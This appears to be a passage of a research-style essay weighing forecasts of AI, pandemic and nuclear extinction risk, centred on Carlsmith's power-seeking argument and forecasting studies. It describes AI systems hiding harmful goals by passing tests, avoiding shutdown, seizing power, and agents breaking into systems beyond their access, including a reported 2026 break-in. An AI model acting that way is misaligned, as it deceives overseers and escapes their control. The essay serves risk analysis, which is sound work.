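| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
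| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

People might use an AI system prone to seizing power even if they knew the risk. Carlsmith compares this to breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than people, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would take power if that got them more food, and their owners might know it. But in a pandemic the pressure to use them would be enormous, and politicians and companies that refused would lose to rivals that didn't. An AI system might also hide the problem, since it has a reason to behave well in tests if being used would serve its goals.

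He is less sure that the damage would keep growing. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control. He also expects "warning shots", meaning failures in weaker systems that people notice and correct. History suggests that people respond to some warnings but not others. After several accidents, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have. But climate change is still getting worse, even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

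Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises. Setting the first two to 100% would raise the estimate only to 9.9%, so he had probably also raised his probability for a later premise.

The final probability is very sensitive to the inputs. When he tried low and high values that he found plausible, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Someone who gives each of the six premises 50% gets 1.6%. Giving each premise 90% doesn't feel extreme, but it makes catastrophe more likely than not, at 53%.

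### Does multiplying steps give the wrong answer?

Critics complain that a chain like this one makes a risk look smaller than it is, because people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get a total above 11% from ten steps. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes this complaint about an optimist who broke the argument into five stages. To check for this problem, Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, though he had long thought in terms of six and knew his earlier answer. He also points out that some events do require many things to happen, and that a direct guess can hide this.

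A chain of premises also covers only one route to catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes how competition could push companies to hand decisions to AI because people are too slow, until nobody can take the decisions back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes dangers in which people gradually lose influence even though no single AI system misbehaves. Such outcomes don't depend on the trillion-dollar failure in Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking systems that don't fit his premises. He leaves out dangers that don't involve power-seeking, so his figure doesn't cover all existential risk from AI.

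Nate Soares, who reviewed the argument at Open Philanthropy's request, thinks it should run the other way, with survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose people survive only if developers find a method that reliably controls very capable AI, every leading developer uses it, and governments stop everyone else. If each has a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 34%. The arithmetic is valid in both arguments, so the choice between them depends on whether one thinks humanity would be fairly safe if nobody did anything special, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

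The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Dependence between the steps is another common objection, and it can still cause errors if people fail to imagine what they would believe in that situation. Suppose each of six steps has either a 90% or a 30% chance, with the two equally likely, so the average is 60%. If a separate coin toss settles each step, the overall risk is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. If one underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, settles all six at once, the overall risk is 27%. The correct figures for the successive steps are then 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, because each step that happens is evidence that the chances are 90% rather than 30%. A forecaster who used 60% for every step would underestimate the overall risk by a factor of almost six.

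With separate coin tosses in the example above, the median risk is only 2%, but someone who doesn't know which case she is in should use the average, 4.7%. Similarly, if there is a 40% chance that a candidate's odds are 70% and a 60% chance that they are 45%, the candidate's chance of winning is 55%, and further uncertainty about the odds makes no difference. This is a problem for the low estimate in Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*. *Dissolving AI Risk* used a statistical model to represent uncertainty about every step. One low value at any step makes the total low, so most of the model's runs gave a low risk. The headline result, 1.6%, is low for the same reason as the median in the example.

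A harder objection to answer is that the premises already contain most of the conclusion. Carlsmith defines the systems he is worried about partly by their understanding of power over people, and premise 3 then concerns whether they would seek it. A reader who doubts that AI systems have "objectives" in the required sense, as the reviewer Ben Garfinkel did, will find that the argument assumes what she doubts. The argument isn't strictly circular, because people do reject individual premises. But Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises all come from his general impression of the danger, so dividing that impression into six parts shows where he disagrees with others without giving much independent support for his 5% estimate.

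### Where the reviewers disagreed

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects responses from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, ranging from 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so these figures don't measure what experts in general think.

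Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise, and they made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their medians with the estimates of Carlsmith and two reviewers, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad, who also thinks Ord's estimate for pandemics is far too high.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
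|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 75% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 65% | 1% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build such systems and that safe ones will be much harder to make, compared with his 21%. But they were far more optimistic about what would happen next, giving only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, while he gave 40%. They seem to think that AI will be hard to control but that people will cope.

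They also gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%. This disagreement is mostly about values, because someone who thinks the AI systems might create a good future, or that people might live well under them, can accept every factual claim and still reject the conclusion.

Some forecasters' overall estimates differ from the product of their estimates for each step. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he shared the worry that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median direct estimate was 1%. Some of that gap arises because the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products, but a factor of five is large enough to suggest that people reason somewhat differently when they estimate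 the steps than when they estimate the overall risk.

### Reference classes

Instead of reasoning about how AI works, an analyst can ask what usually happens in similar cases. The difficulty is choosing the cases.

No past technology has wiped out humanity, but the risk this implies for the next one depends on how many technologies are counted, which the historical record doesn't determine. Under Laplace's rule, 100 major technologies without an extinction give the next one a risk of 1 in 102, or about 1%. Counting only 20 gives 4.5%, and counting 1,000 gives 0.1%. Past technologies may also be a poor guide to AI, because none of them could make plans of its own. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it.

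Past predictions of doom have all failed. Carlsmith takes this kind of evidence seriously and says that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong. He also admits that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. But the failed predictions count more heavily against someone who says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone than against someone who says there is a 5% chance. If 20 independent dangers each had a 5% chance of ending humanity, there would be a 36% chance that none of them did.

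A more alarming comparison is with the arrival of humans. The fate of chimpanzees now depends on what people do, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If developers create something more intelligent than people, it may gain similar control over people. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. People can also choose how they build and use AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. The reference class also has only one member, since no other species has ever dominated the planet in this way.

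These comparisons give risks ranging from tiny to large, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. They are still a useful check on extreme views. Someone who puts the risk below one in a million has to explain why the human example is almost irrelevant, and someone who puts it above 90% has to explain why all the examples of people adapting to new technology are almost irrelevant.

### The cases for near-certainty and for almost no risk

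Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They argue that developers can't directly choose an AI system's goals. Developers train the system until it behaves well, and many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour. Only a few of those goals would lead to a good future if a very powerful system pursued them, but nearly all would give the system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Growiec and Prettner report that the two also stress that people have to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can't correct a system that is already too powerful to stop.

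In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praises the report but says its 5% estimate is much too low. He expects few useful warning shots because he thinks there is only a narrow range in which an AI system is capable enough to do serious damage but not yet capable enough to avoid correction. He also expects governments and companies to respond badly to any warnings they get.

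This argument is strongest if AI systems improve so quickly that the first dangerous one is far ahead of all others. It is weaker if capabilities grow gradually, since people would then have many chances to practise on systems they could still stop, and could use other AI systems to help detect and contain a dangerous one. Carlsmith adds that an AI system can be better than people without being all-powerful, and that it would still need money, computers and factories or workers. Someone can also accept that the problem is hard without thinking catastrophe is nearly certain. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists estimates of 20% from Paul Christiano and 19% from Katja Grace, who both take the same dangers seriously.

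At the other extreme, Thorstad's estimate is 1 in 5 million, mainly because he gave 0.1% to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build and 0.5% to the claim that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent loss of power. He thinks Carlsmith gives too little argument that intelligent systems would tend to seek power at all. Other reviewers suggested that making AI more capable might require solving the safety problem along the way. David Wallace suspected that nobody will be able to build such capable systems without understanding their goals, and an anonymous software engineer suggested that better control might be necessary for making AI more useful.

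Thorstad's estimate requires 99.9% confidence that safe systems won't be much harder to build. Developers do have a commercial reason to build AI that follows instructions, but no argument from Thorstad or the other reviewers seems strong enough to justify that confidence. A sceptic who thought there was a 10% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and kept Thorstad's other figures, would put the total probability at about 1 in 45,000, which is still very low but a hundred times higher than his.

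### Two camps that argued for eight weeks

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should help. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament complained that members of their group had barely argued. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller study with 22 people in April and May 2023, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute called the study an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

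The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism movement. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

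The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. This exercise was a better test of whether argument can settle the matter than the tournament was. But it included only 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so we can't tell from it which view is more common.

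The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, and estimated how far each possible answer would move them. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. So both groups thought they could still disagree almost as much in 2030, after seeing how AI had developed.

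The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. The question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each. But many sceptics apparently doubt that AI will transform the world this century more than they doubt that it could do great harm.

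A summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) gives disagreement about the burden of proof as another reason for the deadlock. In effect, the two groups started from different priors. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing that something unprecedented was coming, while the concerned group thought that creating something cleverer than people was dangerous unless somebody could show that it was safe.

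### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes

The clearest change is to premise 1, that someone will be able to build such systems by 2070. Growiec and Prettner collect predictions of when transformative AI will arrive. Such AI would do every economically valuable task better than people, which is a higher bar than premise 1 sets. In April 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 2032. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premise 1 a probability of only 25% when he reviewed the argument, but by 2024 he was predicting transformative AI in 2027. Companies now sell systems that plan and act, so it is also hard to doubt that there are strong incentives to build them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that American politicians increasingly describe AI as a race with China, though they don't think China is yet determined to race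 to superintelligence.

Even so, someone who accepts Carlsmith's other figures would raise the total only from 5.1% to 9.9% by becoming certain of the first two premises. Aschenbrenner's original total of 0.5% would rise to 2% if he became certain of premise 1. Faster progress could matter more through its effect on the later premises, because it leaves people less time to learn from early failures. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, since engineers now rely heavily on AI agents that write code. They also note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through purchasing and production before they change anything.

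There is also new evidence about whether people can control AI systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the tasks people set them, but no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This seems to be the kind of warning shot Carlsmith had in mind, since his examples include AI agents breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources.

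How much the break-in should change anyone's estimate depends on how surprising it would be if AI were easy to control. Suppose such a break-in is twice as likely if safe systems are much harder to build as if they aren't. Premise 3 then rises from 40% to 57%, and the total from 5.1% to 7.3%. If the first two premises are also treated as certain, the total is 14%. But agents may break into a computer because it helps them complete their current task, without aiming to keep control afterwards. That would still be a serious failure, but weaker evidence for the kind of power-seeking that the argument needs. The damage was also far below a trillion dollars, and people found out what had happened, which is mildly reassuring about their ability to correct failures in today's systems.

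Developers' own risk assessments bear mainly on premise 3 and on whether a company would knowingly release a dangerous system. A developer that reports a problem with its own model is acting against its commercial interest, so the report deserves serious attention. A clean result is less informative because, as Carlsmith warned, a capable system with the wrong goals would know what its testers wanted to see and might pass the same tests as a safe one. Each assessment also covers only one model and can't show how a much more capable successor will behave. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, rated developers' preparations against existential risk poorly, giving none of seven companies more than a D in a summer 2025 index reproduced by Grey and Segerie.

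None of this gives a frequency of catastrophe. To estimate one from incidents, an analyst would need to know how often each kind of incident leads to disaster, and none has so far. After ten break-ins without a disaster, Laplace's rule would give the next one an implausible 1 in 12 chance of ending humanity. Near misses are a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war because they also can't show how often such events lead to disaster. The risk from AI is even harder to estimate, because the systems that might cause a catastrophe don't exist yet, whereas nuclear weapons work much as they did in 1962.

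The number of reported break-ins could also be misleading. It could rise even if each agent became safer, because more people are using AI agents and looking for failures. It could also fall because systems became more selective. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect, so they might stop making attempts that would fail. If break-ins became rare over the next few years, analysts could reasonably disagree about whether developers had fixed the problem or the systems had learned to wait for a better opportunity.

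## How does AI change the other two risks, and where is the overlap counted?

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe without escaping human control. It might help a terrorist make a pathogen, or help convince a president that missiles are coming. Such disasters could be counted as AI catastrophes or as pandemics and nuclear wars, so anyone comparing the three risks has to estimate how much AI adds to the other two and decide where to count the addition.

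### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The institute then described 13 results that AI might achieve by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. The median expert forecast rose to 1.5% for several of them, including if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about why laboratory experiments go wrong.

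Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030. But the institute, working with the non-profit SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. People who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have imagined a much more capable system than o3. On learning that o3 had passed, they could reasonably decide that the test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought. A later survey suggests that many forecasters would. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists made after the institute had published o3's result. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, on a slightly broader question that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The participants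 were different, though, and some may not have heard about o3.

The 0.3% is itself uncertain. The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, and counting Covid-19 as 0.3 of a laboratory escape, as in the earlier estimate, gives about 0.4% a year before allowing for any other accident or any attack.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reaches a similar answer with a model. He considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and multiplies how many people could make a suitable virus, how many would try, how many would get past the authorities and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. If AI gave another 10% of science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and also helped with planning, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an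 epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%. The median estimates from eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model were 0.1% and 0.6% respectively.

Righetti's 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a far wider range than the sevenfold effect of AI. Much of this uncertainty comes from inputs that no test of an AI model can measure, such as how many people want to start an epidemic. But the same inputs affect the estimates with and without AI, so the ratio of the two estimates may be more reliable than either one. The institute's fivefold increase is similar, but it only mildly supports his ratio because he drew partly on a forecasting survey that the institute helped to run.

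Safeguards could cancel most of the increase. The institute's median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two kinds of protection were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their best models from being copied or tricked into giving dangerous help, and major economies would have to require suppliers of synthetic DNA by law to screen their customers and orders. In July 2026 Gammack wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening in the United States was still largely voluntary. He runs a company that screens orders, so he would gain from a law that made his competitors do the same. By November the United States had imposed new rules on DNA orders, according to a *Science* report that Homeland Security Newswire lists, but the second protection also requires laws in other major economies.

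### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, which is different from passing a written test. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' filters for dangerous questions switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus, in a laboratory that already had the equipment and materials.

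Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the team that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

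The partial results are more favourable to AI, as people who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The result's implications for later models are less clear. Companies released four new leading models during the trial's eight weeks alone, according to a post by one of the people who ran the trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot might not help much. But a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models frequently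 gave incorrect advice. Developers are steadily reducing such errors, so this trial may not be reassuring for long.

Beginners may also learn to use AI better. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work for the models to examine. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task for which the researchers checked this. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. METR therefore considers it unclear whether such trials understate or overstate the danger.

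After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the other group did, they gave a median of 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold improvement in a real laboratory to only about double the risk, whereas the experts in the 2025 study had multiplied the risk by five based on a written test. Differences between the two groups of respondents may explain part of the gap, but the later estimate seems more sensible, because lack of skill is only one of the things that prevent an attack.

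AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Developers' judgments of how much their models help novices depend heavily on which kind of evidence they consider. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safety measures in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) concluded that the company's new model offered novices no material help.

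Reflection's conclusion is stronger than its evidence. The company asked a small number of participants to write plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory, and compared its model with another AI model, Kimi K3. This comparison can show that one model adds little beyond the other, but a small sample with an extreme result can't show that neither helps. The earlier developers' position is also weaker than it sounds, since a company may be unable to rule something out because it hasn't run a good enough test.

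Almost all of this evidence is about how often epidemics would start rather than how likely they are to cause extinction. At 1.5% a year, we should expect about 1.5 human-caused epidemics per century that each kill over 100,000 people. For these to add a 1% risk of extinction, about 1 in 150 would have to kill everyone. If AI helped beginners copy known viruses, most of the resulting epidemics would leave nearly all of humanity alive. Extinction risk would increase more if AI helped skilled teams design a pathogen worse than any nature has produced, but METR notes that a trial of that would be much harder to run.

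### AI and nuclear war

In a widely reported King's College London study, language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers. The 95% figure describes how models behaved in a simulation, not the probability of war. It would be relevant to the real risk only if a government let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or relied on one for advice.

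AI could instead make human mistakes more likely. Officers might trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. Petrov correctly doubted his satellite system in 1983, but he might have found it harder to doubt a system that was seldom wrong and gave a fluent explanation for its alarm. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that AI will speed up fighting, so commanders will have less time to think and may end up choosing from options generated by software.

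AI may also threaten the weapons that deter an attack. Countries keep some missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after a first strike. If a government believed, even mistakenly, that a rival's AI could find those missiles, it might be tempted to fire them before it lost them. A crisis might also start over AI itself, for example if one country threatened to bomb a rival's data centres because it expected the rival to gain permanent military superiority from AI.

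AI might also reduce the risk of nuclear war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes hypothetical AI analysts that explore millions of ways a crisis might develop, where human staff can examine only a handful, and leave the decision to people. A leader might then notice a way out that nobody had suggested. Software that could explain a false alarm in one minute instead of ten would also give decision-makers more time. It is therefore uncertain whether AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war overall.

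The main forecasts of nuclear war don't isolate AI's share of the risk. In the Open Nuclear Network's 2024 survey, experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and superforecasters gave 1%, but those figures cover every cause. An analyst could try to estimate AI's share with a model such as Barrett and colleagues', by raising or lowering the rate of false alarms and the chance that a leader believes one. Decision time has a large effect in that model, so AI could matter a good deal if it changed how long leaders have to decide. But the new inputs would be guesses, and the model covers only war by mistake. For now, the routes by which AI could affect nuclear risk are plausible reasons to adjust an estimate, but we don't know by how much.

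### The same 1% in different rows

Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to make a virus that it could not have made alone. An analyst who sorts disasters by weapon would count this under pandemics. So would an analyst who sorts them by who intended the deaths, since the AI had no goal of its own. Ord's AI figure would also exclude this case, because it covers only misaligned systems. An analyst who sorts by what made the attack possible would count it under AI, as the Lancet Commission does. If a misaligned AI system made the virus in order to kill people, sorting by intention would put the disaster under AI, but sorting by weapon would still put it under pandemics.

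Public discussion mixes these schemes. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* describes a common fear of AI causing human extinction "perhaps via bioengineered pandemics". The 2022 tournament's nuclear questions, reproduced in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, covered deaths from "incidents involving nuclear weapons". Deaths in a war that began because AI software misread a radar signal would count, but a participant might reasonably have had the same war in mind when answering the questions about AI.

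As an invented example, suppose the risk of extinction over the next century is 0.5% from nuclear war, 1% from engineered pandemics that need no AI, 1.5% from AI catastrophes that involve no pathogen, and 1% from pandemics that people could start only with AI's help. If at most one of these can happen, the total risk is 4%.

| Where the last 1% goes | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | AI | Apparent total |
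|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under pandemics | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Under AI | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Under both | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Under neither | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |

Engineered pandemics are the greatest danger in the first row and AI is the greatest in the second, even though both rows reflect the same beliefs about the world. The total in the third row is a quarter too high. The last row could easily arise in practice if one analyst projected pandemic risk from accidents and attacks that predate AI, and another considered only AI systems that escape control.

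The 1% can sometimes be counted twice. A law on DNA orders and a better chatbot safeguard might each prevent the same attack. It would be right to credit either policy with the full 1% if the other didn't exist, but wrong to claim that the two together remove 2%.

### Why the risks don't simply add up

Even when each disaster has a clear category, adding the probabilities gives the chance of at least one disaster only if no two can happen together. Otherwise the overlap has to come off:

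P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Small, independent risks overlap very little. If two such risks each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of both is 0.25% and the chance of at least one is 9.75%. But these dangers share causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of intense rivalry between great powers this century. If the rivalry occurs, there is a 25% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and, independently, a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe. If it doesn't, neither catastrophe happens.

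Each catastrophe still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance of at least one is now 8.75%, and the chance of both is 1.25%, five times what it would be if they were independent. Two separate 5% figures also leave out the most useful fact about this world, that preventing the rivalry would remove both dangers.

Extinction can happen only once, so if forecasters estimate how likely each cause is to be the one that ends humanity, their probabilities can be added. But these figures depend on each other. Better protection against nuclear war would leave more people alive to face dangerous AI, so the AI figure could rise slightly without AI becoming any more dangerous. A nuclear war that humanity survived might lower the AI figure by destroying chip factories and delaying advanced AI for decades.

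Some routes to extinction might not be counted in any of the separate estimates. A nuclear war could leave a billion survivors hungry and without working hospitals, and an engineered pathogen might then kill them, though neither disaster alone would have caused extinction. A nuclear specialist might leave this out because people survived the war, and a biologist might leave it out because a healthy world could have contained the pathogen. The sum of the estimates can therefore be too low as well as too high.

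The tournament's figures show no obvious sign of double counting. The superforecasters' medians for the three dangers add up to about half their median for extinction from any cause. The specialists' figures add up to about 4.6%, while the median for extinction from any cause among all the experts is 6%. Heavy double counting would tend to push the sums above the totals, but it could still be present because the totals also include natural disasters and causes that nobody named. Organisers could identify the overlap by asking forecasters separately about pandemics with and without AI's help, wars with and without it, and AI catastrophes that involve neither.

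## How accurate and how stable are such forecasts?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction occurred. But the 2022 tournament also asked about events over the following few years, such as how well AI systems would do at mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025.

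### The first three years of results

Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a small difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

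But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who expected little to happen would therefore have scored well on them without knowing much about the subject.

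AI was the exception. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
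| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, since faster progress in language models would affect all of them. If they were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Any one result alone is only two to four times as likely. The results are still decent evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would improve, though both groups underestimated it.

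Special knowledge may not be the whole reason. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

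Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems fix software bugs. The best score was 72% when people made their forecasts, and some expected it to reach about 90%, but it ended up nearer 80%. Faulty marking may partly explain the difference, because an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found it in at least 16% of the problems.

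### What can success by 2025 show about 2100?

If the most accurate participants had also given the lowest extinction risks, or the highest, that would be some reason to trust their view. They did neither. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. (In the public sample, more accurate people did tend to give lower risks, but people who answer carelessly might do badly on the short-run questions and overstate small risks too.)

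Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because 38 questions are too few to test small probabilities well. If 38 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 68% chance that none of them happens, and if each has a 0.1% chance, there is a 96% chance. So the results usually won't reveal that a forecaster has confused 1% with 0.1%. Ruling out a 1% rate at the usual 95% confidence level would require about 300 such events, none of which happened. Ruling out 0.1% would require about 3,000.

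Human survival to 2100 would be poor evidence about whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The experts' estimate implies a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI and the superforecasters' implies 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

The results on AI progress tell us more about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the specialists' 3%. The superforecasters could therefore accept that they were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and still disagree with the specialists about the danger. Another test of their view on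 speed will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will barely favour either group.

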